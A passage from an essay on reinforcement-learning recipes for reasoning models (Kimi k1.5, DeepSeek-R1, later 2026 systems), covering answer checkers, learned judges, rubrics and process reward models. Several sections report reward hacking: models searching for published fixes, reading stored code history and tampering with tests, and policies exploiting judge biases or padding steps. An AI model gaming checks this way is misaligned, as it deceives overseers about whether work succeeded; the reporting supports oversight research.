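Du and colleagues started with a model that had more training than the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning on about a million text examples and another million that combined text with images. They then gave it a "warm-up" on a small set of long chains of thought with verified answers. They produced these chains by careful prompting and chose them to show planning, evaluation of intermediate steps, reflection and exploration of alternatives. We therefore can't tell from k1.5 whether such habits appear without examples, because its developers taught them first.

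The reinforcement learning that followed had a very simple objective. For a problem x with reference answer y\*, the policy writes a chain of thought z and an answer y, and training maximises the expected value of

r(x, y, y\*), which is either 0 or 1.

When training Kimi k1.5, Du and colleagues counted a chain of thought as good if it led to a right answer, and the reward didn't grade the individual steps. For code, the reward came from running tests. In mathematics, the same expression can be written in many forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), so they trained a model to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer.

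Their algorithm, a variant of a method called online mirror descent, looks different from GRPO on paper but leads to a similar update. It too weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, penalises the policy for moving far from an earlier version, and has no value model. The main difference in the weights is that k1.5's algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For groups of eight, the two methods give these weights:

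| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, right / wrong | k1.5, right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO give relatively more weight to problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Du and colleagues got some of the same effect through their choice of problems. They moved from easier problems to harder ones, and they sampled each problem in proportion to its failure rate, so a problem that the policy solved 20% of the time came up eight times as often as one that it solved 90% of the time.

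The Kimi k1.5 team wanted long chains of thought, but not needlessly long ones. They first trained on correctness alone, then added a length reward, which could have slowed down learning if used from the start. It compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest in its group. Suppose these have 2,000 and 6,000 tokens. A correct answer's score falls steadily from +0.5 at 2,000 tokens to −0.5 at 6,000, so an answer with 3,000 tokens gets +0.25. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short but still loses points for being long, so one with 5,000 tokens gets −0.25. The team multiplied this score by a weight and added it to the main reward.

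Du and colleagues emphasize context length most, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. They raised it to 128,000 tokens for reinforcement learning and found that performance kept improving as it grew. But if most answers in a batch take 5,000 tokens and one takes 80,000, expensive chips sit idle until the longest one finishes.

Kimi k1.5 was trained with partial rollouts, where a rollout is one response sampled during training. The system limits how many tokens of a response it generates in each round. If the limit is 30,000, it stops an 80,000-token response at that point, saves it, and continues it in the next round, finishing in the third. Meanwhile, other machines work on shorter responses. The system also detects repetitive text and cuts it off early.

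This work is a large part of what made the simple reward usable. The policy learns from a long chain of thought only after it reaches an answer, and generating all the tokens up to that point takes compute.

### Making tests and removing guessable questions

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had too few tests and used known solutions to create more. For each programming problem, k1.5's base model wrote a generator that produced 50 test inputs. The team ran ten correct submissions on each input and kept the test if at least seven gave the same output. They kept the problem only if at least nine of the ten submissions passed every remaining test.

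About two thirds of the problems in a sample of 1,000 were dropped, even though each already came with correct solutions. About 614 had a single correct output for each input, so they needed no special judging program. The team got generators with at least 40 valid tests for 463 of these, and 323 passed the last check. Checking answers to coding problems took more machinery than it might seem to need, and both companies depended on people having solved the problems before.

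A reliable check can still reward bad reasoning, as with the lucky trace. Du and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and proofs, where this happens most. For general questions, they also had a model guess the answer up to eight times without any chain of thought, and dropped the question if any guess was right.

The filter is much stricter on questions with few possible answers. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, the chance is under 1%. The filter would also remove questions with a less obvious weakness, such as a type of puzzle whose answer is nearly always zero.

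DeepSeek, by contrast, used multiple-choice questions for all 22,000 of its science problems and many of its logic problems, because a program can mark them objectively. A policy that picks at random among four options will get two answers in a group of eight right on average. With two right, as in the GRPO example, each correct guess would get an advantage of +1.73.

Lucky guesses mostly add noise over many questions, because they don't favour any particular way of reasoning. Cues in the options do more harm, because a policy can exploit them consistently. If the longest option tends to be right, for example, the policy can steadily earn reward by choosing it without working out the chemistry. Moonshot's rule protects against both problems, but it also excludes many science questions.

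Benchmarks don't show which company was right about multiple-choice questions. The two models scored similarly in mathematics, but DeepSeek's mathematics problems weren't multiple-choice, so we can learn little about its science data from those scores.

### The scores in January 2025

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | 95.9% | rating 1444 |
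| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | rating 2029 (percentile 96.3) |
| o1, in DeepSeek's comparison | 79.2% | 96.4% | rating 2061 (percentile 96.6) |
| k1.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% | percentile 94 |
| o1, in Moonshot's comparison | 74.4% | 94.8% | percentile 94 |

The rows for o1 differ because DeepSeek compared R1 with the December version, while Moonshot's mathematics figures for o1 match those for the September version. Both companies could fairly say they had caught up with OpenAI on these tests. The gap between R1 and k1.5 on AIME is less than one problem out of 30, so the scores don't show that either training method is better.

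These results are now dated. Microsoft AI's June 2026 report *MAI-Thinking-1* gives a score of 97.0% on AIME 2025 for a model it presents as competitive with others of similar size.

### Do the recipes of 2026 keep the same core?

Microsoft's training recipe resembles those for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, in some places almost word for word. Its first prompt for training on science and mathematics is DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero. It uses GRPO with the same advantage formula as DeepSeek and applies the same advantage to every token in a response. It scores answers by comparing them with a reference, using algebra software or an AI judge, or by running code on tests. It also has a language reward and a length penalty, which is weaker on hard problems so that the model can write longer responses to them.

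MAI-Thinking-1 is also evidence that R1-Zero's reasoning need not have come from AI-generated text in its pre-training data. Microsoft AI added no text generated by language models to its own pre-training data, tried to remove such text from the web pages it used, and began reinforcement learning from a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. The method still worked, though it took a very long run. When a run collapsed, the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on successful chains of thought from that run and continued training from there.

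Several of Microsoft's changes deal with weaknesses that were already visible in 2025. The system first samples 16 answers to a problem and discards the problem unless between 5% and 80% are right, to avoid groups that are all right or all wrong. If the problem passes, the system samples more answers, up to a total of 128, and applies a similar filter. The team also replaced GRPO's fixed upper limit on changes in probability with an adaptive one, because a tight limit made the policy's answers too uniform and a loose one made them too random.

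Microsoft largely agreed with Moonshot about guessable questions. Multiple-choice questions made up 10.6% of its source problems and proofs another 33.3%, and it had a language model rewrite nearly all of them as questions with open answers. For instance, "Prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" could become "What do the first n odd numbers add up to?" The model rewrote each problem three times, and Microsoft dropped the problem if the versions didn't agree. It kept a few multiple-choice questions to train the policy on the format. Rewriting avoids discarding a third of the data, but the policy is still rewarded for the result and not for the proof.

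Training sets have grown much larger. Microsoft's science and mathematics set has over 5 million problems and its competition code set has 160,000, while DeepSeek had about 80,000 problems across all subjects. For software engineering, Microsoft started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with about 266,000 tasks that a program could set up and grade.

That work also shows that models can cheat a reward based on running tests. Microsoft found models searching the internet for the published fix, looking it up in the history stored with the code, and tampering with the tests. It restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading, but says some ways of cheating, such as altering the software that runs the tests, are still hard to prevent. It uses language models to watch for them.

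DeepSeek has since kept the first half of R1's training process and replaced the end. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It fine-tuned each one and then trained it with GRPO, using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that were easy to verify and a language model that judged responses against a rubric for the rest.

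R1's last stage combined all the kinds of reward. DeepSeek now uses on-policy distillation instead, with more than ten specialist models as teachers. The final model writes a response, a specialist provides its own probabilities for every possible next token at each position, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. This gives the final model detailed guidance on every token, which GRPO never provides, but the teachers were themselves trained partly with outcome rewards. Microsoft similarly trained three specialists, merged them by fine-tuning one model on their responses, and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

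Moonshot has also continued with reinforcement learning. It trained *Kimi K2.5* (2026) on text and images jointly. In July 2026 it released *Kimi K3*, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it names reinforcement learning as the main feature of the model's post-training. According to unofficial research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine experts for different subjects and amounts of thinking, then combined them by on-policy distillation from several teachers. If the notes are right, Moonshot and DeepSeek now organise training in nearly the same way. It is unclear how much of K3's reward still comes from checking answers.

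## Where did learned judges still supply the reward?

Learned judges supplied part of the reward for both Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot trained one to mark mathematics answers during k1.5's reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek trained two to score R1's responses to general requests. Both companies took the judges' designs from work on human feedback, so the judges are the best evidence in either report that oversight research contributed to reasoning models. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the judge was given the correct answer.

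### Kimi's two judges for mathematics

Du and colleagues built two versions of the reward model that checked k1.5's mathematics answers against reference answers. Each version received the question, the reference answer and k1.5's response.

The Kimi k1.5 team built two judges. They modelled the simpler one on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. They fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples to return a single number indicating whether a response was correct. They trained the other on a dataset of about the same size that included written reasoning, so it compared the response with the reference answer step by step before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the simpler judge was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning judge about 98.5%. The team used the reasoning judge to train Kimi k1.5.

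That gap matters a great deal when an algorithm compares answers within a group. If errors are independent, the scalar judge marks all eight answers in a group correctly only about 26% of the time, compared with 89% for the reasoning judge. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one, Kimi's algorithm gives that answer a weight of +0.875, even though the policy should have learned nothing from the problem.

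Kimi k1.5's main training loop therefore used a learned judge for mathematics, the task that made these models famous. Du and colleagues don't report a comparison run that used the scalar judge or rule-based matching. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics with rule-based matching and got similar scores, so the learned judge was probably more convenient than necessary.

### What OpenAI's critics were for

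Du and colleagues cite two papers to support having the judge reason first. One is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, who belonged to an OpenAI team working on scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI output that people find hard to evaluate unaided. They trained CriticGPT, which reads a question and an answer, usually Python code, and writes comments on the answer's faults. They wanted to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's responses, because training on human feedback can't work well if the raters miss mistakes.

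The CriticGPT team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so that the team would know what the faults were. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores as the reward when training CriticGPT with PPO.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with its help found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second raters working without critiques found one in only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. The critic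 also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, though contractors working with it removed some of these.

McAleese and colleagues wanted to make human judges better, an aim they explicitly distinguish from improving the underlying model's abilities. They assumed that better ratings would lead to better models, because testing this would have cost too much. Moonshot removed the human judge and used the learned judge's verdict directly to make a model better at mathematics.

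The citation therefore shows that a capability team found oversight research useful, but not that Moonshot needed this paper. CriticGPT wrote comments for people to read, which is quite different from marking answers against a reference, and writing out the working before an answer was already familiar from chain-of-thought prompting.

OpenAI has kept using the idea for something closer to its original purpose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), by a co-author of the critics paper, describes a model that reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive.

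### The judges in R1's later stages

DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge some of the examples for R1's supervised training. The prompt, printed in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the answer under review, and required it to write an analysis before calling the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt listed major errors in key reasoning steps as grounds for rejection, so this judge could have caught the lucky trace in the baker's problem if DeepSeek showed it the working. DeepSeek used these judgments only to choose examples for the next model to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

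R1's last training stage used learned rewards for about 66,000 general requests, such as creative writing and role-play, and for 12,000 prompts about harmful content. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for each type of prompt.

For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge which was better. It ran the comparison four times per pair, with the responses in random order to limit any bias towards the first one, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to give long answers higher scores. During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user would see. The harmlessness model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the chain of thought as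 well.

This was human-feedback training with a language model replacing most of the humans. It seems to have made R1 much more pleasant to use. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the last stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses, from 62.1 to 87.6, and on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6 to 92.3. Accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

However, a language model judges both of those tests, and DeepSeek had collected its preference labels with ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that this kind of judge scores highly. There is some evidence that people liked R1 too. In January 2025 it shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. But those users were voting on the result of all four training stages, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect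 of the learned rewards.

DeepSeek used the reward models in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The supplement plots a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek explains that a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's biases, and gives this as one reason it didn't use trained reward models for the reasoning tasks.

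The plot is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's explanation suggests. A policy that practises writing and role-play might get worse at programming even with a perfect judge of its writing. To show that the helpfulness model was scoring responses too highly, one would want people's ratings of the same responses, which the plot doesn't include.

### Judging with and without the answer

| Judge | Has a reference answer? | What its verdicts did |
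| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi's reasoning judge | yes | supplied the reward for mathematics |
| DeepSeek-V3, for R1 | yes | selected examples for supervised training |
| R1's helpfulness model | no | supplied reward in the last 400 steps |
| R1's harmlessness model | no | supplied reward in the last 400 steps |

A judge with a reference answer checks whether the policy's answer means the same thing. For the baker's rolls, it has to recognize that "fifteen rolls" and 15 are the same answer. Good prose doesn't help a policy much, since an answer of 14 is wrong however persuasive the response is. That may be why Moonshot could use a learned judge for its main reward and report no trouble with hacking, while DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps.

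Only a judge that needs no reference answer can help with problems that have no known answer, which were the problems oversight researchers cared about most. In the January 2025 recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, these judges scored general requests but not mathematics or code. The scoring function that reranked o1's exam solutions also worked without answers, but OpenAI reported using it only after training. Both Chinese companies left out proofs, the hardest case in mathematics.

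The case for oversight research would be modest if developers trained only on work with short answers to compare, but it gets much stronger when they want to train on work without such answers.

### How DeepSeek trained a judge of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published ten months after R1, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took up the problem that R1's developers had set aside. They begin with an argument an oversight researcher could have made, that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that the reasoning is what matters in a proof. They add that models trained on final answers often judge obviously flawed proofs to be valid.

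They began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions
- 0 for a fatal flaw

They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the proof's problems and gives it a score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's, provided the verifier followed the required format.

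Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques too, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The higher rating is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement.

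With these judges in place, they trained a model to write proofs. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-score) × (quality of its self-assessment).

Suppose the verifier gives a proof a score of 0. If the model rates its own proof as perfect, the reward is 0. If it reports the failure and correctly explains the flaw, the reward is 0.24. A good proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The formula therefore rewards the model for reporting errors, and rewards it more for fixing them before finishing.

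As the proof-writer improves, its mistakes get harder to find, so a fixed verifier would miss more of them. Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining theirs on new proofs. To label these proofs, they had the verifier examine each one many times and used the meta-verifier to filter out false alarms. If enough valid critiques agreed on the lowest score, they gave the proof that score, and if no criticism survived the filter, they gave it a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

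Human experts graded the final results, and their grades are better evidence than any score from the system's own verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. These runs also used the verifier heavily at test time. The system started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't separate the verifier's contribution at test time from its contribution in training.

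This is the strongest case for oversight research in DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek used expert labels, written critiques and a model that checks another model's criticism because it lacked a reliable answer to check against. McAleese and colleagues had described critique as the first step of recursive reward modeling, an older proposal in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. DeepSeek's meta-verifier looks a lot like a further step, although its aim was better mathematics.

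Developers can also reward proofs without a learned judge by having a model write them in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. Shao and colleagues note that one such system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six IMO problems. This approach extends the engineer's answer checker to proofs, but only those that can be expressed in the formal language.

### OpenAI's olympiad model

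OpenAI also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, using an experimental model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Alex Wei, who led the work, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the team was excited early on by progress on tasks that are hard to verify, because earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on rewards that a program could check. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" had contributed a lot to the result.

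Noam Brown, also on the team, told Sequoia Capital that they avoided Lean because they wanted general methods. Wei added that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can express in formal language. The team planned to use the same techniques outside mathematics.

None of them said what graded the outputs in training. Three former IMO medallists marked each final proof and agreed unanimously, but that was part of the evaluation rather than training. When Scientific American asked about the training process, Wei said only that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and discourages bad behaviour. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem instead of inventing a proof. A reward like DeepSeek's would encourage leaving the problem unanswered, but other rewards could produce the same behaviour. The natural guess is that a learned judge graded the outputs, but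 this is unconfirmed, as it is for o1.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

Outside mathematics, developers increasingly break the judgement into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For a letter apologising for a late delivery, a rubric might give 3 points for an apology, 2 for a new date and 1 for staying under 200 words. A language model decides which criteria the letter meets. If the letter includes the apology and the date but is too long, it earns 5 of the 6 points, for a reward of about 0.83.

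*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer is a special case of rubric scoring in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches. That's true of the formula, but a program can check whether a number matches, while someone has to judge whether a letter really apologises. Rubrics can also supplement an answer checker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work on mathematics in which a rubric penalises spurious reasoning that leads to a right answer, as in the lucky trace. DeepSeek-V4's specialist models learned partly from rubric scores.

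### How long does a judge hold up?

The obvious reply to all of this is that a learned judge is useful only for as long as it resists exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias in a judge's scores doesn't cancel out over many responses the way noise tends to. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that are long, flattering or claim to be good, the policy can raise its reward by writing more of them.

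Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this happens. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Three stronger models not used in training checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, the team counted how many of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit were rejected by all three checkers.

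| Training judge | Agreement with the checkers before training (medicine) | New credits rejected by all three (medicine) | New credits rejected by all three (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. Even if a judge agrees with better judges 83% of the time, its mistakes soon make up most of what the policy appears to learn. This is a reason for some caution about Kimi's 98.5%, since accuracy in a spot check doesn't show how accurate a judge will be after a policy has adapted to it for thousands of steps. Kimi's reference answers leave much less to exploit, though.

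The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made much the same mistakes, but the weak one made them about seven times as often.

The results also support using strong judges. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of the run, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models can also exploit answer checkers, as Microsoft found when its models tampered with tests.

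A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Even when the strong judge supplied the reward, judges that applied the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges that compared the responses without rubrics preferred the model as it was before training. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, probably because the rubrics mostly listed things to include.

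DeepSeek dealt with the weakness of R1's helpfulness model by stopping training early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose when to stop without a panel of better judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is absent. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, although the judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked.

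## Why were rewards for individual steps left out?

DeepSeek and Moonshot both trained their January 2025 models without a process reward model (PRM). DeepSeek had tried one and decided that it added too little to justify the computing power it took. Du and colleagues list PRMs, along with value functions and Monte Carlo tree search, as complex techniques that Kimi k1.5 did not need. These decisions were surprising because most published comparisons, including one by DeepSeek, had found step rewards to be at least as good as outcome rewards.

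### How a PRM learns to score steps

The best-known PRM comes from OpenAI. Lightman and colleagues had people read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no worked solution to compare with, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first bad step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To learn more from each label, the team mostly chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

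The PRM is a language model that reads a solution and predicts a label at the end of each step. A step's score is the probability that the step is good, and the whole solution's score is the product of its step scores. If the two steps of the clean trace for the baker's rolls get 0.98 and 0.97, the trace scores 0.95. If "6 + 9 = 15" in the lucky trace gets 0.10, that trace scores 0.10, even though its answer is right.

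Multiplying the step scores works well for short solutions, but a flawless chain of 100 steps that each score 0.99 would get only 0.37. Some later process reward models (PRMs) use the lowest step score instead.

A developer can use these scores to rerank finished solutions, choose among next steps during a search, or provide rewards in reinforcement learning. A PRM that works well for reranking may not work well as a reward. Its scores don't change the solutions being reranked, but a policy in training keeps adapting its text to the scores.

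### Two comparisons that seemed to disagree

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. As described earlier, imitating human-written steps led to about as many wrong answers but fewer reasoning errors. That result involved no PRM, since "process feedback" there meant learning from good examples.

The team also trained a PRM on 9,856 step labels and used it to train the policy. The policy generated 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate the finished traces. A parallel run instead used a learned judge, trained only on whether final answers were right, to pick the best of 96 complete traces. The two runs had nearly the same results, with 12.9% of final answers wrong for the PRM and 12.7% for the judge. Reasoning errors were 3.8% and 3.4%, a difference well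 within the uncertainty.

So a judge trained without any step labels could do the same job as a PRM. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the judge than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. Their model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and each method chose one solution per problem:

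| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| PRM | 78.2% |
| Judge trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The PRM's lead over the others also grew with the number of solutions. The PRM was still ahead on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the judge.

The two trained models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. The team therefore repeated it with small models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers so that every model could learn from the same solutions. The models trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of data.

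They attribute the advantage to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused its failure. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" adds little information, while a step label shows where the error is. They also think the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues comes from the number of labels, because in their own experiments a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

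This was strong evidence for PRMs as rerankers, but it didn't show whether they could provide useful rewards for training a policy. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". In the paper, however, only the PRM learned from the step labels. Lightman and colleagues deliberately used no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions.

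### Step labels without people

Paying people to read every step is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) replaced these readers with a procedure borrowed from game search. It takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. The "hard" rule counts a step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, while the "soft" rule scores the step by the share that do. If two of eight continuations from "4 + 6 = 10" reach the right answer, 15, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

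Several members of the team worked at DeepSeek. They compared the hard labels with their own judgements on 160 steps from grade-school problems, and the two agreed on 86% of the steps when they used four continuations. Using more continuations made the labels less accurate, because it was then more likely that at least one continuation from a bad step would reach the right answer by luck.

They then did what Lightman and colleagues had not, and used the PRM as a reward in PPO, the standard algorithm with a value model. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

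| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO, learned judge scores the whole solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, PRM scores each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards raised scores by about two points on each benchmark, and by slightly less on MATH for a second 7-billion-parameter model. The responses were no more than 512 tokens long, which is very short by later standards.

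In the same experiment, reranking with the PRM beat a majority vote on MATH before reinforcement learning, by 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards, the majority vote did better, by 42.3% to 41.1%. *Math-Shepherd* concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy.

A more fundamental problem is that the better a policy becomes at correcting its mistakes, the less these labels help locate them. A policy that reliably rejects "4 + 6 = 10" and starts again will reach 15 from almost anywhere, so the hard rule would label nearly every step good, and the soft rule would do little better.

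### DeepSeek's comparison in 2024

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), eleven months before R1, and described versions for outcome rewards and for step rewards. In the step version, a PRM scores every step of every response in the group. GRPO then normalises all those scores together, as it does outcome rewards, to give each step a score r̃. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores of the current step and all later ones:

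A(token) = r̃(current step) + r̃(next step) + … + r̃(last step)

DeepSeek tried training a model with 1.3 billion parameters with and without step rewards. It reports that step rewards did better on two benchmarks, in a plot without exact figures.

This result is compatible with DeepSeek's decision to leave step rewards out of R1, because the 2024 experiment compared two trained reward models. Even the outcome reward came from a trained model that scored the whole response. DeepSeek did use an answer checker in another run, but the algorithm in that run only imitated right answers and never penalised wrong ones. No run combined GRPO with a plain answer checker, the combination that later trained R1-Zero.

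Other conditions had changed as well by January 2025:

| | *DeepSeekMath* | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 1.3 billion parameters in the comparison, 7 billion in the main run | 671 billion parameters |
| Outcome reward for mathematics | trained reward model | mostly rule-based answer checker |
| Length of responses | at most 1,024 tokens in the main run | 8,793 thinking tokens on average, on 2024 contest problems |

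Model size seems to matter a great deal. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek reports that its early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME. As their responses grew longer, these models repeated themselves and couldn't make use of the extra text. Larger models improved substantially, though DeepSeek also got good results from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Step rewards may be most useful for a weak model writing short solutions, which was the only case DeepSeek had tested in 2024.

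### DeepSeek's three reasons

DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping PRMs in a short account of unsuccessful attempts in the *Nature* supplement. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the PRM it tried, so we can only check whether the reasons fit the other evidence.

DeepSeek's first reason is that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training their model to put each step on a new line. R1-Zero had no such training, and its text contains half-finished calculations, doubts and restarts. It is unclear, for example, whether "Wait" counts as a step. It is neither true nor false, but it may be the most valuable word in the trace where the model recovers.

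It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct. DeepSeek says that automatic labels may not be good enough and that human labelling doesn't scale. Even careful human labels contain many errors. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%, citing a discussion among the dataset's users. Automatic labelling takes much more compute when solutions are long. With eight continuations per step, a 10-step solution needs 80 continuations and a 200-step solution needs 1,600, each of which might run to thousands of tokens.

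The last reason is reward hacking, which DeepSeek calls inevitable once a trained PRM supplies the reward. Developers can retrain the PRM as the policy changes, but that takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek knew this from experience, because it had repeatedly updated the reward model in one set of its 2024 runs.

Adding up step scores makes reward hacking easier. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing the scores of later steps also sums the PRM's errors, so a policy can gain reward from steps that the PRM overrates. For example, if a PRM gives an above-average score to "Let me restate the problem," a policy could raise its total by restating the problem ten times. PURE, a method covered in the survey, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, so adding harmless steps doesn't increase the reward.

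"Inevitable" is still too strong. A developer can stop training early, as DeepSeek did with R1's helpfulness model, or combine the PRM with an answer checker. DeepSeek's overall judgement is more moderate. It says a PRM is good at reranking responses and can help guide a search, but that these advantages were limited compared with the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also says its failures don't show that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

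### Should a wrong step be penalised?

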